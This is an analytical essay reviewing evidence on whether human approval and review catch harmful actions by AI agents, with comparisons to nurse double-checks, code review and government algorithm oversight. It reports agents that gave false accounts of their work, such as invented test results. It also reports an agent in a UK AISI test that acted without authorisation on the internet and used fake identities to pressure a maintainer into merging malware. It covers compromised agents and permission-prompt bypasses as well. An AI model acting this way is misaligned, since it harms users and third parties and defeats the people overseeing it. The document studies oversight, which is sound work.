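Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether a warning would make people look for trouble when they otherwise wouldn't. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. In every task, a simulated attack had compromised the agent, so that it gave its user a distorted result or acted against the user's interests. Participants thought they were just using an AI assistant to get work done.

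One group saw a disclaimer at the start. A second saw a reminder beside every reply from the agent. The third saw an alert when the agent produced suspicious output, and had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Their first measure, risk perception, counts anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure". Their second, accurate identification, also requires a correct description of the attack. By the first measure, participants perceived 8.6% of attacks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert, or 14.1% across all three groups. Li and colleagues emphasise the 8.6% figure, which is the result for the weakest warning.

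Far fewer people could correctly identify the attack. The figure was 2.7% with the disclaimer and appears to be 17.2% with the alert, although Li and colleagues call both numbers perception rates at one point.

These percentages are probably shares of tasks, not people, because Li and colleagues also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. They describe random assignment to groups of about 100, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only these sizes produce the overall 14.1%. If participants weren't randomly assigned to the warnings, the groups may have differed from the start.

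Every task in the experiment included an attack, so the results can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent. A warning could make everyone answer "unsure" more often and raise the perception rate without improving sensitivity. The increase in correct descriptions is better evidence, because people couldn't identify the attack from general unease alone. But the alert appeared at the suspicious output, which did part of the detecting for them. A real alert would also interrupt harmless work, and people might learn to dismiss it.

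The alert helped most where people could check the output easily. Perception rose from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it searched the web. It rose only from 8% to 15% for travel planning and from 9% to 15% for email, where checking meant comparing itineraries or working out whether messages were genuine. With 60 people in the alert group, each of these rates is based on only about 20 participants. The pattern still makes sense, since an interruption prompts people to check but doesn't make a difficult check easier.

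### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Li and colleagues argue that people know which tasks are dangerous but don't behave more safely in them. Participants rated the attack on the medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of these attacks.

However, participants gave these ratings after the tasks, when they were answering questions about the attacks. People may agree that a distorted medical report is serious without having thought about that risk while preparing one. The experiment also did not measure whether people who noticed an attack stopped it. Li and colleagues found mostly a gap between judging a harm to be serious and noticing it, which is different from the programmer who sees that a command is dangerous and approves it anyway.

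Three-quarters of participants said that they often checked what AI systems produced, but those who reported more checking, or more confidence in spotting problems, perceived no more attacks than the rest. Only 24% of the disclaimer group confirmed having seen the disclaimer.

Li and colleagues also claim that technical experts did worse than other people, but chance could easily explain the difference in the disclaimer group (6.8% against 9.6%). The effect of expertise may also depend on the task, since knowing Python helps someone find a fault in Python code but may not help them notice that an agent has been turned against its user.

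Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still noticed nothing often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, much as the green ticks may have reassured people reading Magentic-UI's checklist.

In both groups, more than 90% of the people who perceived an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks would be good training. This is plausible, but it rests on what people said straight afterwards, and nobody tested them again. *Looks Fine to Me* measured people's behaviour in a second round and found that it improved, but without a comparison group the study could not show why.

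### Comparing the experiments

The experiments measured different steps from a harmful action to its correction. In the table, "fixed" means that the researchers chose in advance which problems people would encounter.

| Experiment | How often problems arose | Whether people noticed | Whether people stopped or corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, plan-based strategies | Less often | Depended on whether risky moments stood out | Gains weaker than those in prevention |
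| Tang and colleagues, supervising instead of working alone | Fixed | Slightly less often, by self-report | Avoided 85%, up from 72% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | Fixed | 54% with either display | Not tested in the third study |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, second round | Fixed | 54%, up from 31% | 51%, up from 28% |
| Li and colleagues, alert instead of disclaimer | Fixed | 25%, up from 8.6% | Not tested |

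Chen and colleagues were the only ones to let the number of problems vary, so only they could find that a form of oversight made problems rarer. The other experiments kept the number fixed, which makes them better tests of detection but means they can't measure any problems that planning might have prevented.

Detection was better when an alert appeared at the suspicious output and in a second round after feedback. Both results are uncertain, because the group sizes in one experiment are in doubt and the other had no comparison group. But both changes gave people a specific reason to suspect the work they were reviewing. The disclaimer only warned about AI in general, and most people did not notice it.

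Greater suspicion can improve detection in finished work in a way it can't at a bare approval prompt, because a programmer who doubts a piece of code can test another case and may find the missing refund.

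## Records from deployed agents and the people who supervise them

Companies whose agents are in daily use can count far more approval decisions than any experimenter can, but they rarely know which approved actions did harm. Most published figures cover one product, Claude Code, and come from Anthropic, which sells it.

### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. The share refused therefore fell from 7% to 3%, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

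Even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove on its own that people have stopped reading the requests. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and users refuse 300, the refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Evidence that people approve without reading has to come from other sources, such as the test in which 1,053 testers let most of the planted commands through.

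At least 290 of the 300 refusals in this example would be of harmless requests, and most real refusals probably are too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A model classed only 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, and these included ordinary actions such as sending an email to a customer. The share of permission requests that are harmful could be higher, because some harm is reversible and permission prompts tend to cover riskier actions than the average tool call. But if harmful requests are anywhere near this rare, people must refuse mostly for other reasons.

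### Rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with about 3% of single requests. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more often. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. If a user would refuse each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, and rejected every plan containing such a step, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading them any more closely.

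A rejected plan counts as a detected harm only if it contained a harmful step and the user rejected it because of that step. A programmer may also reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, leaves out a feature or would take too long, and Anthropic doesn't publish users' reasons.

Rejecting a plan can lower the occurrence rate of harmful actions even if nobody recognised a harm in it, but the rejection is weak evidence of how the same programmer would respond to a harmful command at an approval prompt.

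### Commands that never reach a prompt

The approval rate excludes every command that runs without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Users can also write allow-rules, which let commands that match a pattern run without a prompt. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter. Others allow any command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost any operation without a prompt by putting it in a Python script.

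According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule like the Python one. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had more or less removed the gate. If they are percentages of only those who had written rules, about 24% of all active users had done so.

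These rules make the rise in approvals from 93% to 97% harder to explain. An allow-rule mostly removes prompts that its author would have approved, so the spread of rules should have increased the share of refusals among the remaining prompts, but that share fell. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests. The group answering prompts also changed between March and August, because some users had moved to auto mode.

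### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence from real use is a comparison of harm under manual approval with harm under its automated reviewer. The company selected sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, including only those from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis.

A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales: how severe the harm was, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live service's production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

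Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The company doesn't give the number of sessions or a confidence interval. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size with 100 sessions in each group, but would be very unlikely to do so with 1,000.

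A larger problem is that both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in false alarms alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and that the pipeline flags all of them. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto-mode sessions, the rates are 10 in 159 (6.3%) for manual mode and 10 in 417 (2.4%) for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what makes the pipeline flag a session, or whether it flags the two modes equally often.

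Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was optional in May and June. Anthropic had said in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and people who took that advice would have done their production work in manual mode. Because severity 7 is defined by damage to production systems, their sessions had more chances to reach it, however well they reviewed. This explains the gap at the top of the scale better than the gap at lower levels, because most work could cause lower-level damage.

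Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without being shown to a person. Manual mode still applies the broadest allow-rules, which auto mode sets aside, so a session might count as manually approved even though the harmful command ran under a rule its user had written weeks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say how it treated such sessions.

Even without these problems, the comparison would measure how often harm occurred, not how often anyone detected it. Auto mode may also reduce the number of harmful attempts, because it adds a warning when a web page or file appears to contain hidden instructions and tells a blocked agent to look for a safer route.

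The gap is also smaller than the tester study would predict. If agents attempted the same harmful actions in both modes, and people and the automated reviewer missed the same shares as in that study, manual sessions would contain about eight times as much harm. The flagged sessions contained 2.6 times as much. In both results, more harm got through under manual review, but the two ratios can't be measures of the same thing.

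### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February study also found that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of interactive sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

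Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users check each step before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advised against rules that require people to approve every action.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more reserved, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Automatic approval doubled, while interruptions rose by four percentage points, and about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption. Some of that rise may come from users interrupting where they would once have refused a prompt. Someone who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, but someone who has switched prompts off can only interrupt.

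Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. A person would have to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months before the study appeared. People who use an agent that heavily could already have been more trusting, or more watchful, than other users in their first week.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less simply because less was going wrong.

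A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Less often, they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the published reasons, though these cover only about two-thirds of interruptions, and some of the corrections may have stopped one. Still, experienced users seem to be paying attention mainly to whether the work is going well rather than whether it is safe.

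People are also less involved in the most complex work. When customers' agents worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their tool calls showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

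Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation. But an agent that has misread "old branches" may find nothing unclear in the request and so not ask.

### Reports of lost and leaked files

The 290 public reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

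*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of the 290 reports it studied partly to problems with user review, either because approval was automatic or because the prompt gave the user too little information. Uninformative prompts account for 31 of these, so automatic approval was the more common problem. A report could have several causes, and the model's own errors contributed to 168. Failures in the software around the model, such as a filter that blocked one deletion command but not another, contributed to 218. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its output.

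The 105 cases out of 290 do not measure how often review fails, because people report the folder they lost and hardly anyone reports a deletion they refused. Suppose agents at two companies each attempt 100 harmful deletions, and reviewers catch 90 at the first company and 10 at the second. If users report every loss, those at the first company file 10 reports and those at the second file 90, and every report describes a review that failed. Nobody could work out either company's catch rate from the reports alone.

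The reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed, so they almost certainly overstate how often users notice agent damage immediately. Among reports that indicated when the user became aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately in 83% and never found out in another 8%. The cases in that 8% are known only because security researchers reported them, and they typically involved the theft of passwords or keys.

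The reports are more useful for showing the difficulties a reviewer faces. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary would miss most of this damage. Of the reports with known outcomes, 40% involved some permanent loss, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair.

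Company logs could fill part of the gap because they also contain refusals. Anthropic hasn't published how many of its 52 real cases of overreach were refused by an employee and how many were flagged only afterwards. Those numbers would give a rough catch rate for its staff, but the rate would be too high because it would leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

### When developers read, skip or refuse

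Interviews can capture reasons that usage logs don't record. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Participants decided on permission requests by considering the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but stricter about sensitive data, administrator privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

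These are sensible places to refuse, but a reviewer can do so only when the prompt shows the danger. Participants said they understood agents mainly through outputs, file changes, logs and stated reasoning. They were much less sure what agents did with their data or out of view.

How closely they read also depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake, so the same person may read one prompt and skip the next. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore advises designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, which is what an "always allow" button does.

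Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers had trouble reviewing the volume of code that agents produced, so they relied on shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. It probably is efficient for most code, but it misses silent defects like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

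Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents regularly. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find the work harder. Interviews also depend on memory, and people are least likely to remember approvals they gave without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking study that found developers reviewed code differently from how they said they did.

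### A malicious contribution that a maintainer refused

One well-documented catch comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI was testing how well agents could attack a simulated computer network, and had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

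In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it. The agent created false identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by warning that the change contained a program for installing malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him, and a second account it controlled claimed to have reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir, who didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in a sandbox, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed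 that it was malicious. The maintainer also identified the malware and closed the request.

This is detection in the strict sense, because both people recognised the particular harm and the maintainer blocked it for that reason. They also had advantages that a programmer at an approval prompt usually lacks. They had the code in front of them, it came from a stranger, and none of their own work was waiting on their decision. Most importantly, Demir could settle his doubts by running the code somewhere safe. Without that test, the two accounts might have talked him out of a correct judgement.

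Demir's discovery was also partly luck. Carrier Management (2026), which republished a Reuters report, traces it to a job hunt. Nobody had assigned him to check the change, and many small projects have no second person to review changes.

AISI's own supervision was slower. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they ran. The agent replied to Demir's objection, so it was still active when he raised it.

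AISI had records of everything the agents attempted, which most incident investigators lack, so it could look for harmful changes that people had accepted as well as the one they refused. It found no resulting real-world harm. But one refused pull request is far too few to estimate a catch rate, and AISI did not treat the outcome as proof that review is reliable. It wrote that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented harm, and that no technical barrier would dependably stop a more capable agent.

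## Review steps in hospitals, software teams and public agencies

Nurses, programmers and civil servants approved work by other people or machines long before AI agents began asking permission to run commands. Researchers have studied these reviews by planting errors, observing reviewers on ordinary shifts and tracking what happened after a hospital removed a review step. These reviewers also miss a large share of errors, so low catch rates are not unique to the review of AI agents.

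### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and examines the syringe without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse states the answer, for example "five milligrams of morphine", and the second nurse only has to agree. An approval prompt resembles a primed check because the programmer sees the agent's command before forming their own view of what to run.

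Double-checking of medicines spread without much evidence that it works. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the practice is widespread in English hospitals, although regulations require it only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found only 13 relevant studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

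*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a later, larger study in which Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a paediatric hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses did a primed check in 93% of those cases and an independent one in 1%. The policy clearly told nurses not to share details beforehand and included a flow chart of each person's role.

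Where the policy required a double check, observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses that received a complete double check and 71 per 100 doses that received an incomplete check or none. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital procedure. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and nurses may have skipped it when the dose was routine.

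The observers recorded errors in what patients received, so they could not tell how many mistakes the second nurse caught. If first nurses prepared doses less carefully because someone else would check them, the second nurse could catch a fair number of mistakes without reducing the number that reached patients.

The same study had a more favourable result for checks that nurses chose to make. When the policy left the decision to them, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference was statistically significant after adjustment. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for a second check probably has a doubt, which gives the colleague something to look at. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate these two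 explanations.

### Why nurses confirm instead of checking

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observations of paediatric units, calls primed checking "performative at best". Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and priming let them do so when staff and time were short. Some nurses also thought familiar drugs and patients didn't need a full check. One said of a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That was probably true of nearly every such dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the procedure, lists low perceived risk, interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers.

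A double check can also miss an error even when it covers the faulty step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have intercepted at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses checked the faulty step and did not notice the error, while in the other 15 the check left that step out. A more complete check could have caught those 15, but adding steps would not have helped with the 14. The nurses were working in a simulated emergency, where people have less time than on a ward round.

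Time pressure is not the only reason reviewers miss errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, 55% of participants noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. The median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check.

### Testing independent checks

Two randomised simulations suggest that a second nurse can help catch more errors. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, with a compulsory second check, or midazolam, without one. All 21 pairs in the double-check group noticed that they had the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. Only 7 of the double-check pairs noticed a wrong dose,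 compared with 2 of the single-check pairs.

The dose error was in the prescription itself, so comparing the syringe with the order would not expose it. Somebody had to check whether the prescribed dose suited the patient's weight. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rules require, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the second check.

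Westbrook's own team published the more informative trial in March 2026. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines. The last column of the table is a calculation of what pairs would have caught if each nurse had performed as well as when checking alone and one nurse's misses had been unrelated to the other's.

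| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught by an independent pair | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Experienced nurses gained nearly as much from a partner as the theory allows. Less experienced nurses gained nothing, and their apparent loss of six points could be due to chance. Their solo rate was higher than the experienced nurses', but that doesn't explain the lack of gain, since a partner should still have caught some of the 27% they missed alone.

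Westbrook's team attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, apparently because they relaxed when they knew someone would check after them. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* mentions that many practitioners value the procedure mainly as a way of sharing responsibility, an attitude that would encourage loafing.

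A review gate can therefore make the work that reaches it worse, which is the opposite of deterrence. A programmer who knows a colleague will review the finished code may read the agent's commands less closely along the way, and the colleague may assume the programmer has already read them.

Westbrook wants hospitals to end compulsory double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs". This probably refers to each nurse's own performance as first checker, because the trial's main result was that pairs as a whole caught more errors than nurses working alone.

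Her case is stronger on time and on what nurses do in practice. In the trial, an independent check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and nurses told the researchers that it wasn't feasible on a busy ward. The Sydney observations support this. A hospital that makes double checks compulsory will mostly get primed ones, so the 78% catch rate applies to a procedure that hardly anyone follows.

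She also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the error figures came from staff reports, and removing the second nurse removes someone who might have noticed and reported an error. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on staff reports, but they have so many other causes that a few extra drug errors would barely affect them.

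The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends the selective use of independent double checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it accepts that good studies are scarce but disputes the inference that double-checking has no proven benefit. The later trial supports the institute's view that a properly independent check can work, at least for experienced staff. Both sides would have nurses make fewer double checks, and they differ mainly on who should choose which ones to make.

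### Planted flaws in code

Code reviewers usually have more time than nurses and can read the whole change. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers. A change to a program for managing staff holidays contained one of two planted security flaws, both caused by failing to check what a user types in. Participants did not know that the study was about security.

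One version allowed SQL injection. The program pasted a user's text directly into a database command, so someone who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Textbooks often use this example, and the pasted command was visible in the code. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Nothing in that code resembled a familiar attack, so the reviewer had to imagine someone trying a negative number.

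Participants found the SQL injection much more readily than the unchecked number, although the same kind of change would fix both. Ordinary overreach by an agent is more like the unchecked number. A command that deletes a colleague's branch looks dangerous only if the reviewer thinks to ask whose branch it is.

After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. A significant share then found it, so they evidently had the knowledge to recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it. However, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found it. No group took a second look without the warning, so some of the improvement may come from reading the code twice.

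A second experiment dealt with this problem by comparing separate groups. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared how 150 participants reviewed a code change with two planted vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. One group received no special instructions. Another was asked to focus on security and to read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist, which was general for one group and short and written for the flaws in that change for the other.

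Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities, according to Braz and colleagues. The improvement is large whether this figure is a ratio of probabilities or a ratio of odds, which many statistical models produce. If it is a ratio of probabilities, at most one in eight reviewers can have found a flaw without the request, since eight times any higher rate would exceed 100%. If it is a ratio of odds, the starting rate could be higher. For example, a rise from 20% to 67% multiplies the odds by eight but the detection rate by only a little over three.

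The checklists added no significant benefit, even the one written for the planted flaws. This may be because the request had already directed reviewers' attention to security, and those who still missed a flaw did not know enough to recognise it even when a checklist item pointed to it.

Neither experiment included a version of the code without a vulnerability, so they can't show how many false alarms the request or the warning would cause. This gap matters less than it would at a yes-or-no prompt, because reviewers get credit only if they point to the faulty code. Both experiments also delivered the message only once. If a company printed "focus on security" above every review, programmers might soon stop reading it, just as most people in the experiment with compromised agents did not notice the disclaimer about AI.

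Records from real projects are harder to interpret. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded code review reduces security bugs, but research on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, contradicts the idea that more reviews and reviewers make code safer. Only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws. Where reviewed projects have fewer security bugs, reviewers may be catching them, or programmers may be writing more carefully because someone will read their work. Well-run projects might also have more review and better code for unrelated reasons. Project records don't separate these explanations, and the experiments measure detection but not whether review makes programmers more careful.

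### Human review of government algorithms

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide, for example, who receives a benefit or whom to investigate, and many governments require an official to oversee the result. The official usually sees the algorithm's recommendation before forming a view, much like the second nurse in a primed check.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people can't perform the functions the policies assign to them. He also argues that, because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

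The second criticism depends on the first, but it would hold even if officials caught some errors. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly cut off benefits for 100 people a year, and an agency adopts it only because officials will review each case. If the officials catch 30 of the errors, the review step has still increased harm, because 70 people lose benefits they would have kept had the agency never adopted the algorithm.

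Officials can also cause harm by overruling an algorithm's correct decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and officials correct 30 of those. If they also overturn 3% of the 900 correct decisions, they introduce 27 new errors, so the review reduces the total by only three. At 4% they introduce 36, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without the review. Wrongly refusing a benefit harms the applicant, while a programmer who refuses a harmless command loses only a few seconds. Agencies therefore can't raise the catch rate just by telling officials to be more suspicious.

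Workload makes careful review less likely. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The best reply to Green is that the evidence only shows that people oversee badly under poor conditions. Experienced nurses caught many more errors when a colleague checked independently, and developers found far more vulnerabilities when asked to look for them. Officials might also do better if they assessed a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. They can also hear from the person affected. Someone whose benefit has stopped because of an outdated address can explain the mistake, so the official does not need to be especially good at spotting errors in algorithms.

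This reply is right about what people can do, and Green's first claim goes too far if it means that no form of human oversight improves detection. But Green is criticising policies, and the hospital observations support that criticism. The Sydney hospital's policy included the right condition and explained it in detail, but staff met it in only 1% of cases. An agency that orders officials to exercise independent judgement, but gives them a long queue with the answers already filled in, has little reason to expect better. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. The record of compulsory double checks suggests that agencies should bear this burden of proof.

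### When a second look helped

Independent checking has the best experimental support, from the randomised trial with 82 nurses, although only experienced nurses benefited. A programmer could do something similar by listing the branches to delete before seeing the agent's list, and then comparing the two. This would take longer than reading a prompt, and programmers would probably skip it for routine commands, as nurses do for familiar drugs. It makes more sense for a few irreversible actions.

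Reviewers also did better when they had specific instructions on what to check. In a controlled simulation, ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps that a colleague had set up, using either their usual checklist or a revised one. The revised checklist included an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with the drug label. Nurses caught 16 of 20 wrong-patient errors with this instruction and 3 of 20 without it. The revised checklist also included an instruction to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but no nurse caught any errors of clinical judgement with either version.

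Nurses given the armband instruction knew where to look and what should match, while those reminded to think had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. An approval prompt that reads "Are you sure?" is like the reminder to think. One that reads "Three of these branches belong to other people" is closer to the armband instruction, and better because the reviewer doesn't have to make the comparison. The checklists for code reviewers were also specific but did not help, so naming what to check is not always enough. Specific instructions seem to work best when the check is a simple comparison that people would otherwise skip, and less well when they have to recognise a subtle fault.

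The evidence on how time affects checking is indirect. Independent pairs of nurses took longer than nurses working alone and caught more errors, but the trial did not vary time separately, and less experienced nurses did not improve despite the extra time. Time may be necessary for a good check but not sufficient. Nurses in the observational studies gave lack of time as a reason for priming, so a hospital or company that wants independent checks will probably have to require fewer of them.

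A reviewer also needs information that the first person did not use. For wrong-patient errors, the armband had this information. In the insulin trial, the order and the syringe showed the same wrong dose, so pairs had to compare the order with the patient's weight to catch the error. Two-thirds of the pairs who made a second check still missed it. No trial here varied this information alone while holding the instructions constant, so its separate effect is less certain than the effect of independence. The experiments with AI agents come closer to a direct test, because people caught more violations when the prompt added the user's instructions and a log of what the agent had done.

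## Measuring whether oversight works, and what the law asks

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 requests from a coding agent in a quarter, 100 of which are harmful. Both teams approve 97% of the requests. Team A's prompts name the owner of every file or branch that a command would change. Team B's prompts show only the raw command, which takes longer to read and reveals less.

| | Team A | Team B |
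|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Median time per decision | 5 s | 20 s |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 220 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |

Team B blocks 3% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity (d′) is zero and it does no better than refusing requests at random. Team A's d′ is about 2.9. But team B looks more careful on the first three rows, and a manager usually has only those, because filling in the other two requires knowing which requests were harmful.

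### What the cheap measures miss

The simplest evidence of oversight is that a reviewer exists, but this shows only that somebody had a chance to stop the action, not that they examined it. For example, the nurses who merely confirmed a colleague's answer were present as second checkers.

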